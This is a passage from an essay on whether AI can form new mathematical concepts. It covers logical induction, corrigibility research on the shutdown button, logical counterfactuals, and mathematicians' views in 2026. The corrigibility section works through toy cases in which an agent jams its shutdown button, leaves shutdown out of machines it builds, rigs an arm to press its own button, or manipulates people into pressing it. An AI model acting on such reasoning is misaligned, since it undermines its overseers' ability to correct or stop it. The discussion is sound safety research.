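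Once someone has defined markets, traders and exploitation, the existence theorem is a checkable target. An AI system could have searched for a proof, and Lean could check it. The same is true of the theorem that prices converge and the result that some of the 17 properties conflict.

The criterion itself was never a target in this sense. Garrabrant and colleagues argue for it from its consequences. They designed the algorithm to have two of the 17 properties, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. It lacks three, and they say it is unclear whether it has the other two. These results are evidence that the criterion is fruitful, as Carnap asked of a new concept, and the argument resembles Turing's case for his machines. They claim only that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, and they acknowledge that the algorithm is far too slow to use and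 that most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

But finding the definition and proving the theorem were part of the same job. The definition includes the continuity condition because the proof requires it. A prover given a first draft without that condition could have returned the sentence about its own price as a counterexample. Someone would still have had to decide whether to restrict the traders, exclude such sentences or abandon the idea of a market.

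Most of the ideas needed were also in print. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had called for a weaker form of the bookmaker argument, Scott Aaronson had argued in 2013 that limits on computing time must matter, and others had already used markets to combine predictions. A system good at connecting distant papers might have put these together. Recognising the result as the right one may be harder to automate, although twelve properties out of 17 would have been a strong hint.

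### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It must at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

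These requirements are too vague for a proof, so Soares and colleagues study a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It always chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, a number that measures how well an outcome fits its goals. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that:

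1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button and 3 if somebody does. If the probability of a press is 50%, its expected utility is 6.5. If jamming the button lowers its utility by 1, jamming gives it 9, so it jams the button. Raising the reward for shutdown too far creates the opposite incentive. If a press were worth 15, the agent would want one, and it might behave alarmingly to make the programmers press the button.

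One remedy, which goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), is to make the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. The programmers add a correction of 10 − 3 = 7 to the agent's utility whenever someone presses the button. The agent then expects 10 either way, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. The correction has to be recalculated for each action the agent might take, because the utilities it expects with and without a press can change. If the agent won a lottery and expected 100 without a press, a correction of 7 would leave it with a strong reason to prevent one.

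This satisfies the first requirement, but the fourth fails completely. Soares and colleagues imagine that the agent is about to write the software for some heavy machinery. It can make the machines stop when someone presses the button, which takes slightly more effort, or it can leave this out. With made-up numbers, the choice looks like this:

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
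|---|---|---|
| Utility without a press | 9.9 | 10 |
| Utility with a press, before correction | 3 | −100 |
| Correction | 6.9 | 110 |
| Utility with a press, after correction | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the feature out because the correction grows to fully offset however low the shutdown function rates the runaway machines.

### A correct theorem that misses the point

Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent will never accept a loss in its normal goal in order to change the chance of a press. They also give an example in which the second and third requirements both fail, even though the proof seems to establish them.

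The agent's normal goal gives it a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility without a press is 10. The correction raises its expected utility with a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which presses the button half the time. For the same reason, it would dismantle an arm that presses the button on heads.

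The theorem is correct, and Lean would accept a formal version of it. But it covers only agents that accept a loss to influence the button, and this agent expects a gain. The formal condition also counts some innocent behaviour as manipulation. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make its machines obey the button may reassure its programmers and so make a press less likely. Soares and colleagues say that their formula is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

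The mathematics here is easy. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes the paper's results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. The hard part is saying what the agent ought to do. For example, the fourth and fifth requirements conflict, because making other machines obey the shutdown button takes time away from the normal goal. If the agent should do so no matter what it has to give up, it may use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues don't specify how much the agent should give up, and they expect the eventual framework to look nothing like theirs.

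### What later definitions give up

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues proposed in 2017 that the agent should be unsure of its goal and treat the human's decision as information about it. Suppose the agent thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without letting the human intervene is worth 4 on average. If the human will stop the plan exactly when it is bad, leaving the off switch working is worth 7, so the agent does that. But if the human's decision is no better than a coin toss, leaving the switch working is worth only 2, and the agent does better by disabling it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result weakens when the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. The proposal also assumes that the agent is already trying to satisfy the human's goals, and how to build such an agent is itself an open problem.

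In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined an agent's corrigibility by its behavior rather than its reward. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), their approach works only if the description of the world leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. This excludes many of the cases that worried Soares and colleagues, because an agent that can't represent its shutdown button can't plan around it.

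*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) deliberately gives up the third requirement by proposing an agent whose goal is its own shutdown. If such an agent finds a way to escape human control, it will turn itself off, which also warns people that it had become capable of escaping. Soares and colleagues had already objected that such an agent may manipulate or threaten people into pressing the button. The proposal's defenders consider this problem less serious than it sounds.

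Elliott Thornley drops the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. His agent has no preference between shutting down early and running for longer. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent will choose whichever option comes with an extra dollar, while an agent that can't rank two options can still have no preference when one of them comes with the dollar. Such an agent doesn't need to be unsure of its goal. However, much of the standard theory of rational choice no longer applies directly, because it assumes a complete ranking.

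*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the question. It requires an agent to respect shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, and it drops the ban on causing a request, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. It also sets aside deception and the repair and preservation of safety measures. These changes make the problem easier to solve, but they leave out the requirement that Soares and colleagues had the most trouble with.

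Two papers from 2025 appear to conflict. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* stated that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five requirements across a broad class of environments. In these environments, the agent can either shut down and receive no further reward, or tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the normal maximum for ever. Three months later, *Corrigibility Transformation* claimed to give a method for converting any goal into one that meets the first three requirements and the fifth, with an extension for the fourth.

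Both theorems may be correct, because they may formalise the requirements differently or allow the agent different actions. A proof checker could confirm both, but someone would still have to compare the definitions and decide which version of the five requirements people want. *The Veto Variable*, published in September 2026, still describes building an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

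### Reasoning about an action one won't take

Logical counterfactuals are in a worse state, because no definition satisfies the people who study them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the problem. An agent compares what would happen if it took different actions, but a program that knows its own code may be able to prove which action it will take. It is unclear how such a program should reason about what would happen if it did something else.

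In their example, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The usual method is to calculate the expected result given each action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $5, calculating the expected result of taking it means dividing zero by zero.

Proofs don't solve the problem either. An agent could search for proofs about what each choice would bring. It would take the $5 if it found a proof that the $5 would bring more than the $10, and otherwise it would take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant show that with enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5, even though its rule looks safe. Their argument concerns a statement P: "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

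1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and the second half counts as true because its condition is false.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and anyone who knows the agent's code can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, says that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. P therefore has a proof, which the agent finds, and it takes the $5.

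More thinking doesn't help, since the proof is valid. The agent could look for the shortest proofs first, and in this simple case it would take the $10. But if someone makes the environment complicated enough, the misleading proof can be the shorter one.

Another suggestion is to have the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns from experience. Demski and Garrabrant reply with the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can predict the applicant's behavior. A random theft might be profitable because nobody could foresee it, but a policy of stealing would lose the applicant the job. Through random trials, the agent therefore learns the wrong answer about what would happen if it adopted stealing as a policy.

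Everyone agrees that the agent should take the $10, which gives proposed definitions an obvious test, but a definition that passes is still missing. Logical induction doesn't supply one. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties and leave the status of two unclear, including the ability to give sensible answers about impossible situations. Mathematicians routinely give such answers. When asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, they name particular consequences, although in standard logic everything would follow.

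### What AI systems have contributed

Few AI contributions to agent foundations have been reported from 2025 and 2026. The nearest candidate is *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, which appeared in November 2026. It uses a result by Kosoy, who is well known in agent foundations, but its subject may lie outside the field. Agents running on several Claude models and on GPT-6 Astra found the constructions and proofs, wrote the Lean code and reviewed each other's work. The human author chose the questions, selected among the results and checked the main definitions in Lean.

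Open-source game theory studies programs that can read one another's code before they act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026) formalizes part of the theory in Lean, partly so that language models can search for new proofs. It cites another Lean project from 2026 on programs that decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about each other.

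Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both then cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The same theorem leads the agent to take the $5. Once someone has written down the programs, questions about their behavior are as precise as any in number theory.

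There seems to be no published report of an AI system finding a counterexample to a proposed definition in agent foundations, or proposing a definition that researchers in the field took up. This is weak evidence about what the systems can do, since few people may have asked them to try, and a researcher who got part of an idea from a model might not mention it.

### Refuting definitions as a task for AI

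One argument for expecting AI to be useful here is that much of the field's work already has a checkable target. Once someone has stated a list of requirements formally, a proof can settle whether they are consistent. A proof can also settle whether a faster algorithm could meet a weaker version of the logical induction criterion.

Refuting a definition is often easier still. A program could take the correction formula for the shutdown button, generate thousands of tiny worlds with a few actions and a coin, and report every case in which the agent raises the chance that its own button gets pressed. The example with the coin and the arm would be among the first it found, and a person could check the arithmetic in a minute. Researchers could then discard bad proposals within hours. Lakatos's students similarly improved their theorem by taking each counterexample seriously.

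This is a good reply, and it probably describes what AI systems will do first in the field, but the program needs a formal description of failure. "The agent manipulates its programmers" is harder to formalize than "the agent causes the press", and the formula that Soares and colleagues tried did not cover the arm and included harmless acts. Passing every test isn't enough either, because an agent that never does anything won't resist shutdown or deceive anyone. Only the fifth requirement rules out such an agent.

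A more ambitious experiment would give an AI system formal versions of the ten properties that follow from the logical induction criterion and ask for one condition that implies them all. The condition would also have to be short, because otherwise the system could just join the ten properties with "and". Scoring a definition by how much it shortens existing proofs would help little, because a young field has few proofs to shorten.

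Even this test would start after some of the hardest work was done. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is difficult to formally state the statistical-pattern property that leads to the 10% probability for a digit of π. They cite two earlier attempts, both with Garrabrant as an author.

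## What mathematicians say about AI and new concepts

Few people have tested whether AI can form useful concepts, so much of the public debate rests on mathematicians' opinions. Most of those quoted below believe that no AI system has yet built a new theory, but hardly any claim that none ever could. The quotations are a selection and do not amount to a survey. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) collects similar statements from essays, interviews and lectures, with a warning that they may not represent what mathematicians in general believe. Several of these judgements came before the results of September to November 2026, so their dates matter.

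### Combining ideas without building theory

In early 2026 a high-school student asked Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, whether mathematics loses some of its magic if machines solve problems better than people. According to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Hairer replied that mathematics was quite safe and that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept".

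Hairer belonged to the First Proof team, which had just tried its problems on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. At times the models impressed him by stringing known arguments together with a few calculations in between. But they explained the easy steps at length and hurried through the hard ones. In June he told The Washington Post that of course everybody was impressed, though he found AI proofs laborious to check and somehow not honestly written. He didn't repeat his remark about concepts there, but he doesn't appear to have revised it either. In February, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) didn't dispute his view but warned that the state of the art could change quickly.

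By August there were many more AI results to judge. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi sort them into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others apply known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them. They put the unit distance result in the second group. They think an expert in algebraic number theory who had set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded, but nobody with that background had a reason to look.

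These mathematicians count choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection as creativity, but they had not seen an AI system develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. To them, developing such a framework means identifying the objects central to a question and building a theory of them.

Their claim about the number theorist is a guess about something that never happened, and one could make the same guess about many human discoveries once they are published. Their claim about frameworks is easier to check, and it fits the record up to August. They expected it to stop being true "sooner rather than later", and don't appear to have updated it since the autumn. Henry Bradford shared their impression in a letter to the Guardian, which appears in AInauten's *Surprising AI breakthroughs raise soul-searching questions for mathematicians*, and asked what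 happens to mathematics if this changes.

Another mathematician, with 45 years in the field, writes in a Nautilus essay that AI probably couldn't have discovered compressed sensing by itself. This method, from the mid-2000s, lets an MRI scanner produce an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. The mathematician takes the autumn's results into account, since the essay appeared after the announcement of the Riemann proof.

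A row of 100 pixels shows, in simplified form, how this can work. Reading every pixel takes 100 measurements, but if we know that all but one are black, two are enough. The first is the total brightness, and the second is the total after multiplying each pixel's brightness by its position. If these are 5 and 185, the bright pixel is number 37, because 185 divided by 5 is 37. Real images contain much more detail, but they also have regularities that a scanner can use.

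According to the essay, compressed sensing drew on many areas of mathematics and required some new mathematics. Drawing on many areas is a poor reason to think AI would have failed, since that is what AI systems do best. The essay's better reason is that somebody had to ask the right question, which the author believes current models wouldn't have known how to do. People had slow scanners and thought that fewer measurements wouldn't be enough. Asking how few measurements are enough for a certain kind of image gave mathematicians a statement to prove.

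This is only a belief about what would have happened, and it is hard to test on today's models because their training data includes compressed sensing. The author also allows that AI might have sped up the discovery if people had worked with it.

### Signs that the limit is moving

In March 2025, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI tools would not be able to match the best few papers of 2025 by 2030. The tools would have to work autonomously and cost about as much as human experts. Litt offered odds of 3 to 1, which implies that he thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. In February 2026 he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

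*Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) is an interview that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published on 1 September, about a week before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Its summary credits models with long calculations, wide searches and new combinations of known methods, but also reports Litt's view that they remain weak at building theories and at working out which questions to ask. Litt had therefore become much more optimistic about papers but not equally so about theories, although the best papers of a year often contain some theory.

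Some employees of AI companies see the same weakness. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post in June that he works on a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". He thought their advantage was that they can manage more sophisticated constructions. Some of his own proofs had exhausted him because he had to keep so many things in mind. In August his colleague Noam Brown said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge.

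Both men spoke before OpenAI's October release, and neither appears to have changed his view since. If the model itself generated some of the questions in that release, as several mathematicians suspect, Bubeck's remark needs some qualification, though generating separate questions is different from developing a research programme.

Ken Ono was impressed much earlier, by a much weaker model. In 2025 he and about 30 other mathematicians set problems for OpenAI's o4-mini. According to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he saw reasoning he had never seen in a model and compared it to what a scientist does. He has since moved from number theory at the University of Virginia to training AI, as he discusses in Physics Today. The move suggests that he meant what he said, but it also gives him a stake in being right. He was impressed by how the model worked through problems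 that people had set, which is little evidence of whether a model can find concepts.

Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science went further after the October release, telling The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes". A research programme usually includes ideas about what to study next, but a model can finish one by proving everything already on its list, so his statement doesn't necessarily mean that the model contributed such ideas.

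The Riemann proof made the question harder to answer. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that OpenAI's earlier proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. He thought the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients", at least at first glance. Those ingredients may still not be new to mathematics, and his colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was theory building.

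Levent Alpöge, who took part in the work, was the most enthusiastic. He wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" near the finish line, so his praise is for the last stage of the work, after the two had found their approach.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026), a mathematician at the University of Bath, expects people to remember November as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Yates likens the proof to move 37, which surprised expert Go players when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. The comparison is apt, but it also supports the sceptics, because Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so AlphaGo could make a surprising move without having to devise the rules or the goal.

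### What AI systems owe to settled definitions

Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI succeeds in mathematics largely because people have spent centuries building canonical definitions, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) explains where such definitions come from. The first proof of a theorem is rarely the best. Other mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, look for a better proof, connect it to neighbouring results and eventually put it in textbooks. Developers then train AI systems on the outcome. Tao considers this reworking the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one that AI is least able to speed up.

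Benjamin Collas, who works at a mathematical research institute in Kyoto, reports some practical support for this view in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). Collas writes that AI companies got disappointing results from training on published papers and online forums, so they paid mathematicians to write new training material.

None of this shows that AI systems can't make their own definitions. People depend on old definitions too, and Turing could not have written his paper without the logic he inherited from Hilbert. But if Tao is right, AI should do worse in young fields, where textbooks are few and definitions may not last. Its success with a 167-year-old question about primes would then be a poor guide to how well it will do in those fields.

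Gangloff objects that Tao's account begins too late. Tao follows a piece of mathematics from its proof to the textbook, but Turing's decisive step came before there was anything to prove, when he noticed that a clerk following rules could be treated as a mathematical object. Gangloff describes the omission fairly, but it is deliberate. Tao writes that theory building matters at least as much as problem solving and needs a separate analysis.

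Collas addresses that earlier step, deciding which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names. He contrasts it with finding a counterexample, which he describes as pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction. On 13 August he wrote that no system yet made such choices, but added that he wouldn't bet against one doing so, because he knows of nothing that would stop a system from proposing its own definitions. He doesn't appear to have revised either statement.

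Even then, Collas argues, somebody would have to recognise which definitions are good. One could train a program to rank definitions, but it would learn from what mathematicians valued in the past, while the worth of a new definition depends on what people later build with it. This is a serious difficulty for a program, but people face it too. The mathematicians who first saw Turing's machines had to judge them without knowing what they would lead to.

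Venkatesh's *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* raises the possibility that reasoning machines will change the conceptual language of mathematics. They might do this even if they never propose a definition. If machines did most of the proving, for example, people might care less about definitions that shorten proofs and more about those that help a reader see what a theorem means.

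### What mathematics is for

Much of what mathematicians have written about AI in 2026 concerns the purpose of their subject rather than what AI can do. Tao explicitly separates the two questions by asking readers to assume that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and then asking what mathematicians should want.

His list of goals includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world and training the next generation. In the past, progress on one usually meant progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem had often found a new technique, which students then learned and other people applied elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the other goals. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) gives another reason for counting solved problems: solving an open problem is the easiest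 way to verify that one has done something both new and interesting.

Tao fears that this measure will fail because of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a department rewards its members for each problem solved, they could use a model to solve a hundred minor ones overnight, which would raise the count without anyone learning a technique.

Tao tries to improve on the goal of solving as many problems as possible, and finds that each requirement he adds creates a need for another. Without checking, people would produce many false proofs, but even with checking, they may produce correct proofs that nobody understands. Clear explanations would help, but other mathematicians still have to absorb the results, use them, and eventually rework them into the subject's standard theory. AI speeds up the early steps most, so Tao expects a backlog of unread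 proofs awaiting the later steps.

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he called further blind optimization of problem-solving alone "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the solution, and a machine that goes straight to the answer may cut this exploration short.

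This is partly a claim about how concepts arise, and the history of Euler's formula supports it, since mathematicians got the idea of a hole from its failures and repairs. But a quick solution can also start an exploration, as OpenAI's unit distance proof did when it led to at least five further papers within months. Whether AI leads to fewer new concepts will depend on what mathematicians do after a problem is solved, and it's too early to measure that.

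Collas goes further than Tao and calls theorems a residue of mathematical work. The product, in his view, is understanding, which each reader has to rebuild. In a table in his essay, he claims that machines can mass-produce the residue but not the product. He defines "understanding" at the outset as human understanding and sets aside whether a machine could have its own. Given that definition, no advance in AI could prove him wrong, so we can't infer from his table what AI systems are unable to do.

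Some of the reactions to the Riemann proof rest on similar definitions. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, which 17 million lines of code don't yet do. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. One can accept both views and still think the proof contains a deep new concept that people haven't noticed yet.

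Mathematicians have good reason to value frameworks. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that people have largely forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's original proof about fifth-degree equations, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. But this contrast gives no reason to expect an AI system to produce only proofs like Abel's.

### How reliable the testimony is

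Most of these experts had seen only part of the evidence. Hairer based his February judgement on models that developers have since replaced several times. People outside the companies could use only public models, and in April Tao told Quanta Magazine that the known results were "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). Since November, the difficulty has been that people don't yet understand the Riemann proof. The compressed sensing essay even suggests that mathematicians will need time to be satisfied that the proof is correct, although the Lean and Mathlib communities endorsed it within a day.

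Experts on both sides have interests. Alpöge, Bubeck and Brown work for companies that sell AI, so the two OpenAI employees' admissions carry more weight than their praise would. Still, OpenAI has some reason to reassure mathematicians. It hosted about 40 of them at its offices in August, according to Schneier and Rafi. The First Proof team has no ties to AI companies, but it hoped to counter hype that might scare away students and funders. Mathematicians whose careers rest on judgement and theory also have an obvious reason to hope that machines can't do that work.

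Live Science's 2025 article includes predictions by Tao and by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, and Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* describes a much older one by Alain Connes.

| Who | Date | Judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connes | 2000 | The Millennium problems are "totally inaccessible to computers" | In 2026 AI agents proved one of the official Navier–Stokes statements, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
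| Litt | March 2025 | AI probably won't match the best papers of 2025 by 2030 | By February 2026 he expected to be wrong |
| Buzzard | 2025 | No AI system has told us anything interesting that we didn't know | In November 2026 he helped to verify the Riemann proof |
| Tao | 2025 | Within a few years AI may settle thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile | OpenAI released 372 families of results in October 2026 |

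The doubters in this table underestimated AI, and Tao came closer. In August, a mathematician admitted to a similar mistake in The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, having assumed three years earlier that language models were incapable of original mathematical thinking. These cases are not a fair sample, because people enjoy quoting failed forecasts, and nearly all of them concern proving or refuting existing statements. They are a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that theory building is decades away, but they can't show that it is close.

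The experts also use different words for what is missing. Hairer was looking for a new idea or concept, Schneier and Rafi for a substantial framework, Collas for a choice of definitions, and Bubeck for a broader agenda. The random walk that solved Erdős's problem on primitive sets might already count as a new idea, but nobody would call it a framework. Two of these experts could therefore disagree about whether the same proof supplies what is missing.

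Vague standards are also easy to raise. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's 2014 observation that once your laptop can do something, "it's not mathematics anymore". He meant this to be reassuring, because people had always moved on to harder problems. But anyone who applies the rule to concepts can dismiss each new concept as soon as a machine finds it.

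Buzzard did better in 2025, when he said he was waiting for a computer to prove a theorem that no human can prove. The Riemann proof comes close, although a human helped to find it and Alessandro Masullo may yet repair his own proof. Litt's bet is also a good model because it has a date and a stake, but Litt himself judges whether an AI paper is good enough.

A similar bet on new concepts would be harder to settle. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. If an AI system proposed an important definition, confirming its value could take that long too.
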